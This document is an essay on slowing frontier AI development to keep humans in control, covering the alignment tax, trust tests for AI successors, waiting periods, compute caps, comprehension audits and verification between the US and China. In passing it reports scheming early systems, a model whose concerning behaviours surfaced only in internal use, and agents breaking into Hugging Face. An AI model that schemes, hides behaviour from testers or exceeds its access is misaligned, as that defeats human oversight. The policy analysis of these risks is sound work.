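AI systems could know how to align their successors and still not have enough time to do it. Redwood divides the effort needed to keep a new generation in the basin by the effort needed to make it more capable, and calls the ratio a tax. Greenblatt's imaginary company spends 20 per cent of its effort on alignment and 80 per cent on capabilities, so it can handle a tax of up to 25 per cent. If alignment took ten times as much effort as capabilities, the company would have to spend 91 per cent of its effort on alignment.

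Redwood does not give a figure for the tax, which could be negligible if somebody finds a method that keeps working as AI improves, or well over 100 per cent. It would probably change during the takeoff. It might fall as AI labour became more plentiful, because Redwood expects alignment to benefit more than capabilities research from extra thinking, and less from extra computing power.

A company can accept a high tax only if it has enough lead time, which is how much time it can lose, compared with going at full speed, before a less careful rival overtakes it. Redwood puts the chance that AI systems given a good start would manage the risks with about a month of lead time at ">90%?" (the question mark is in the original). The AI systems would not need to finish the job in that month if they could use it to gain more time.

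That estimate leaves out the chance of a bad start. If there were a 40 per cent chance that the first systems were scheming, and a scheming system always led to disaster, the overall chance of success would be at most 60 per cent. If the chance of success after a good start were 90 per cent, the overall chance would be 54 per cent. Work on preventing scheming could improve the odds, but Redwood thinks that if developers do nothing unusual, slightly more of the risk comes from systems that are not wise, competent or well-meaning enough than from scheming. For a careful developer with months of lead time, it expects scheming to make up most of the remaining risk.

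### Human time before the handover

Deferring to AIs saves human time only after people have decided which systems to trust. Redwood suggests several ways to test them. Developers could give the systems problems from a field that people understand better than alignment, such as string theory, and keep the known solutions out of the training data. They could check whether the systems reproduce unpublished safety research from MIRI and others. They could also give the systems a trial run of the real work.

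AI systems can do years of work in a trial that takes little calendar time. If people plan to defer to them for five months, a one-month trial at 50 times human speed covers more than four years of work. But on the kinds of problem that matter most, people may need many months or even years to check that work. Developers could ask AI to help check it, but they would then be relying on systems they had not yet decided to trust.

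Redwood expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, especially if capabilities are rising quickly. It would be much easier with a few years. This is the strongest reason to think the fourth premise could be true in a fast takeoff. AI may be able to replace human input for almost everything after the handover, but the handover itself depends on human judgement that is hard to speed up. Much of the test design could be done now, on weaker models, although the results may not carry over to systems capable enough to take over the research.

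Companies might also waste the benefits of a successful handover. An AI system with good judgement might tell a company that it had been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train the system to be less honest. The company's leaders might ignore advice to slow down, or order the AI systems to go as fast as possible. Redwood gives the example of leaders who would rather have a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 per cent risk of an AI takeover, than a 20 per cent chance of building it with no takeover risk.

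## Slowing development to keep people involved

Company leaders do not have to order their AI systems to go as fast as possible. By late 2026 some developers had already slowed down a little, although the argument's fifth premise is that nobody will slow the rise. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Anthropic has put off its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

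In July, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help with a slowdown that may become necessary. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out that they did not yet call for a change of pace.

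*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes a pause, which stops development, from pacing, which means choosing its speed and going slower when institutions can't cope. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Since the letter, several people have tried to explain it.

### A wait between generations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a US law for frontier AI companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

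These measures would add reviewers and let them see more, and a separate "speed limit" would give them time. Developers could not use a model significantly more capable than earlier ones to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time.

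If each generation of AI had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about six generations a year, however fast the AI worked. A 90-day wait would allow about four. Suppose a company would otherwise produce a generation every month, each worth ten months of progress at today's pace. Its progress would be ten times as fast as today's, and 1,000 people each reviewing for ten hours a week would supply 52,000 hours of review for each year's worth of progress. With a 60-day wait and the same gain per generation, progress would be at most five times as fast as today's, and the same people would supply at least 104,000 hours. With a 90-day wait, they would supply about 156,000.

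The wait Amodei proposes would mainly improve the decision made between one generation of models and the next. Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only in internal use. During the wait, staff could use a new model for other work, so such faults would have weeks to appear before the model influenced its successor.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule under which staff could use a new model only for safety testing until the wait was over. The developer would send an auditor a short fingerprint of the exact numbers that make up the model, and the wait would run from that day. It might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency the auditor could release one named model early, for instance to counter another model that was already doing damage. This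 rule would contain a dangerous model better, but people would learn less from seeing it at work.

A company could try to avoid either wait by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it. annawang would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small gains add up.

Large steps are harder to deal with, because a wait limits the number of rounds but not the gain in each. In Ord's artificial example, ability rose from 2 to 1,806 in three rounds, which would fit into about nine months even with a 90-day wait for each round. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how far capabilities can rise within a given period. Such a limit would cover Ord's case, though a developer may not know how capable a model is until after training it.

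### How much time a wait would gain

The mathematician Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations would take AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, waiting 14 days for each would gain 84 days in total.

Even that is generous, because it assumes that nothing happens during a wait. Researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. On METR's current trend, a model two months older has a time horizon about two thirds as long. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated this and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", which is about three to six times as long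 as the 126-day delay.

They used a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, whose own staff have published estimates for several measures. The estimates below come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, except the last, which comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
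| Postponing one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

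These figures all come from one group, so they aren't independent evidence. Lifland also says those for the 60–90-day wait are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that the restraint companies have shown so far is worth very little. Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial", and it may be substantial for Anthropic's business, but the company's other research continues during the delay.

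The length of the delay understates how much a wait would help reviewers, who would get two or three months with each important model even if its successor arrived nearly on schedule. But Christiano said in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and for anyone who agrees, 126 days is about a ninth of the time left.

A much longer lag would do more to keep people involved. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that only models trained at least nine months earlier should do or assist AI research. On METR's trend, such a model has less than a fifth of the newest one's time horizon. Researchers would then rely more on their own work, which would slow them down and keep them in practice.

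### Limiting the computing power for research

Larsen and Dean would limit the share of computing power a company can use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent for this, 19 per cent to serve customers and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. A limit of 15 per cent would cut the first figure by more than three quarters. The freed chips would go to customers, safety research and software that screens for misuse.

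The estimated one-year delay is plausible on a rough check. If the company's computing power tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for research inputs as a whole, the company would need about 16 months to regain the amount it had been using for capabilities.

A cap on AI R&D compute protects human input at every stage of development because it slows research itself, rather than delaying the deployment of finished models. It would also work from the first day. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, concludes that a cap is about as good as a long deployment lag or slightly better, and that combining the two would be ideal. A lag's benefits last longer because it keeps the newest models out of AI research however many chips the company buys.

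Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one possibility. In this scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, each country regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing.

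Somebody would have to decide when to impose limits and when to relax them. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI produces, how fast their software is becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Companies would also report how they decide to expand a model's internal use and who oversees it. Governments could then make further development depend on adequate monitoring, or pause particular research jobs in a data centre while letting the rest run. Independent experts could evaluate models before internal use, or work inside companies as resident inspectors do in American nuclear plants.

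### Audits of understanding

People given more time may still not use it to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues would instead make development wait until people understand it.

A comprehension audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its models. The contribution may include hundreds of code changes by hundreds of AI agents, but the people who directed the work and accepted its results are accountable for all of it. Outside auditors study the contribution, then question those people in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, called at short notice so that they can't cram. The people being questioned may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

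They need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their decisions, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain why the finished model acts as it does, because nobody in the industry can. No one person has to know everything, but somebody must be able to answer each important question, because a single critical gap is enough to cause a failure.

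After a failure, work on the contribution stops, and the company can't release or internally use any system that depends on it until auditors verify that the gap is closed. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force while it decides. A team that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. The work also stops if the meeting doesn't take place in time. The company can't punish individuals for failing, because that would give them more reason to hide what they don't know.

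Bodkin and colleagues present the audits as a way to enforce a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It does not specify what the person giving approval must know.

Suppose ten out of every hundred proposed changes to a model are dangerous. If a reviewer approves all hundred unread, 10 per cent of the approved changes are dangerous. If the reviewer understands the changes well enough to reject eight of the dangerous ones and none of the others, that share falls to about 2 per cent. An approval is evidence of safety only if the reviewer would have rejected something worse. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approval without comprehension is "meaningless". Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which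 shows how easily such approval happens.

The statement covers every act of self-improvement, but audits check only a sample. If the failure rate were one in four, 17 random audits would very probably catch at least one failure. If it were one in twenty, catching one with the same confidence would take 90 audits. The audits also have to keep up with the work. A company moving at ten times today's pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress between quarterly audits.

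A team could also pass an audit and still build a misaligned model, because the auditors check whether people know what they did, not how the model will behave. Bodkin and colleagues call the audits an early warning and a safety brake, and acknowledge that the grading is untested. Companies could be tempted to weaken the standard to compete. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, which is most of what the auditors would need, but neither has agreed to let them test its staff.

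### Time before takeoff and time during it

Altman argued in 2023 for going faster now, on the grounds that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it. During takeoff, researchers can experiment on very capable systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Legislators, who usually react to events, can see what they are regulating, and everyone else can get used to AI by living with it.

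Another argument for early progress is that it would make takeoff slower, because companies would use their chips as they got them instead of building up a hardware overhang. Early progress would also come while only a few companies are at the frontier, which would make agreement between them easier. So it could be worth giving up some time now to have more later.

Suppose a six-month pause before takeoff lets enough chips pile up to shorten the takeoff by three months. The pause is then a mistake if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

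The claim about value is persuasive where people learn by observation, as they did when Mythos Preview misbehaved in ways that tests had missed. It is weaker for theoretical work, which people can do at any time. And if ten months' worth of progress happens in one month, people may be too hurried to learn much.

The inference about speed is less certain. Developers can make takeoff start earlier much more reliably than they can make it last longer, because its length also depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how large the experiments have to be. Early success may also attract money for more chips, which could shorten takeoff.

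AI now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and has helped to double its pace. If this is the beginning of takeoff, the valuable time is now, and the argument once used to support speed is a reason to slow down.

A slowdown could still make later AI progress faster. If companies stop training models but keep buying chips, they can train much larger models when they resume. annawang's proposal restricts the use of new models rather than their training, partly because ideas for better software would otherwise accumulate unused. A limit on research computing has the same weakness as a pause in training. On the day the limit ended, the company in Larsen and Dean's example could raise the share of its computing used for research from 15 back to 64 per cent, a more than fourfold increase.

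Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting limits gradually or by restricting new data centres as well. Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on whether people use the time to learn to check a new generation of AI systems reliably, which may let them handle a faster rise in capabilities. If they only wait, they will be no better prepared for it.

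### Rivals and verification

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by continuing no matter what the others do. This fits a company that cares only about market share. A leader who thinks the race could kill everyone might prefer to slow down if the others did, and would then mainly need proof that they were doing so.

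Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Amodei argues for staying in the race. He says that a leading company can lead others to adopt safer practices, because recruits and customers favor companies that have them, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic's 14 days are consistent with this view, since the company hasn't committed to waiting 60 days if its rivals don't.

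A country's lead limits how much it can slow down alone. America's lead over China in AI research is a few months, and a 60-day wait would use up about four months of lead. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without letting China win.

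Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more as AI does more of the research. Even if China pooled its chips and four American companies split theirs equally, each company would still have more than twice China's computing power. The advantage would shrink if export controls failed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow China, because its companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal.

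Any of these rules can fail if a company does forbidden research on chips that nobody is watching. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every rule, including one that only delays the use of a model, therefore needs audited reports of how companies use their computing power.

Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. If the declared centres used 15 per cent of their computing power for capabilities research and a secret project used all of the hidden 1 per cent, the declared centres together would be using about 15 times as much as the secret project. If they used only 1 per cent, the two amounts would be about equal. A treaty that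 slows research more therefore needs inspectors who are better at finding hidden computing power.

Even with verification, the United States and China would need to agree on the terms of a deal. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which the United States may refuse. China would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. A shared fear of losing control of AI makes an agreement more attractive to both countries, but leaves open how they would divide the power that remains.

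### Government power, competition law and delayed benefits

A government that can slow AI companies can also choose which ones to slow. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. Under Amodei's plan, that danger is greatest where an agency has discretion, such as over how long a company must wait. Giving every company the same fixed wait would leave less room for favouritism, but the agency could not extend the wait for a model that performed badly in tests. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgements anyway, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but prefers them to letting companies judge their own work.

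According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already has evaluators on site and could afford the paperwork better than a small rival. But the waiting period would slow the leading companies most, since it applies to models that are significantly more capable, and a company that is catching up could keep using the models it has. Whether the law would favour Anthropic depends on details that Congress has yet to write, such as how capable a model must be before the rules apply.

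White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that major developers backed Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, while policymakers were divided. By December, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Support from other developers created a legal problem. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and a slowdown could look like such an agreement whatever its purpose. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust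 experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same wait for every company would largely avoid the problem, because each could comply without making an agreement with the others.

Delay also makes people wait longer for the benefits of AI. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, and some patients would die waiting for them. The length of the delay depends on the policy. A 60-day wait might put off such advances by about four months, but Plan A puts off superintelligence by ten years. Limiting the computing power used for research would give up some future benefits but provide others now. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company that has cut capabilities research to 19 per cent increases the share of its computing power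 that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent.
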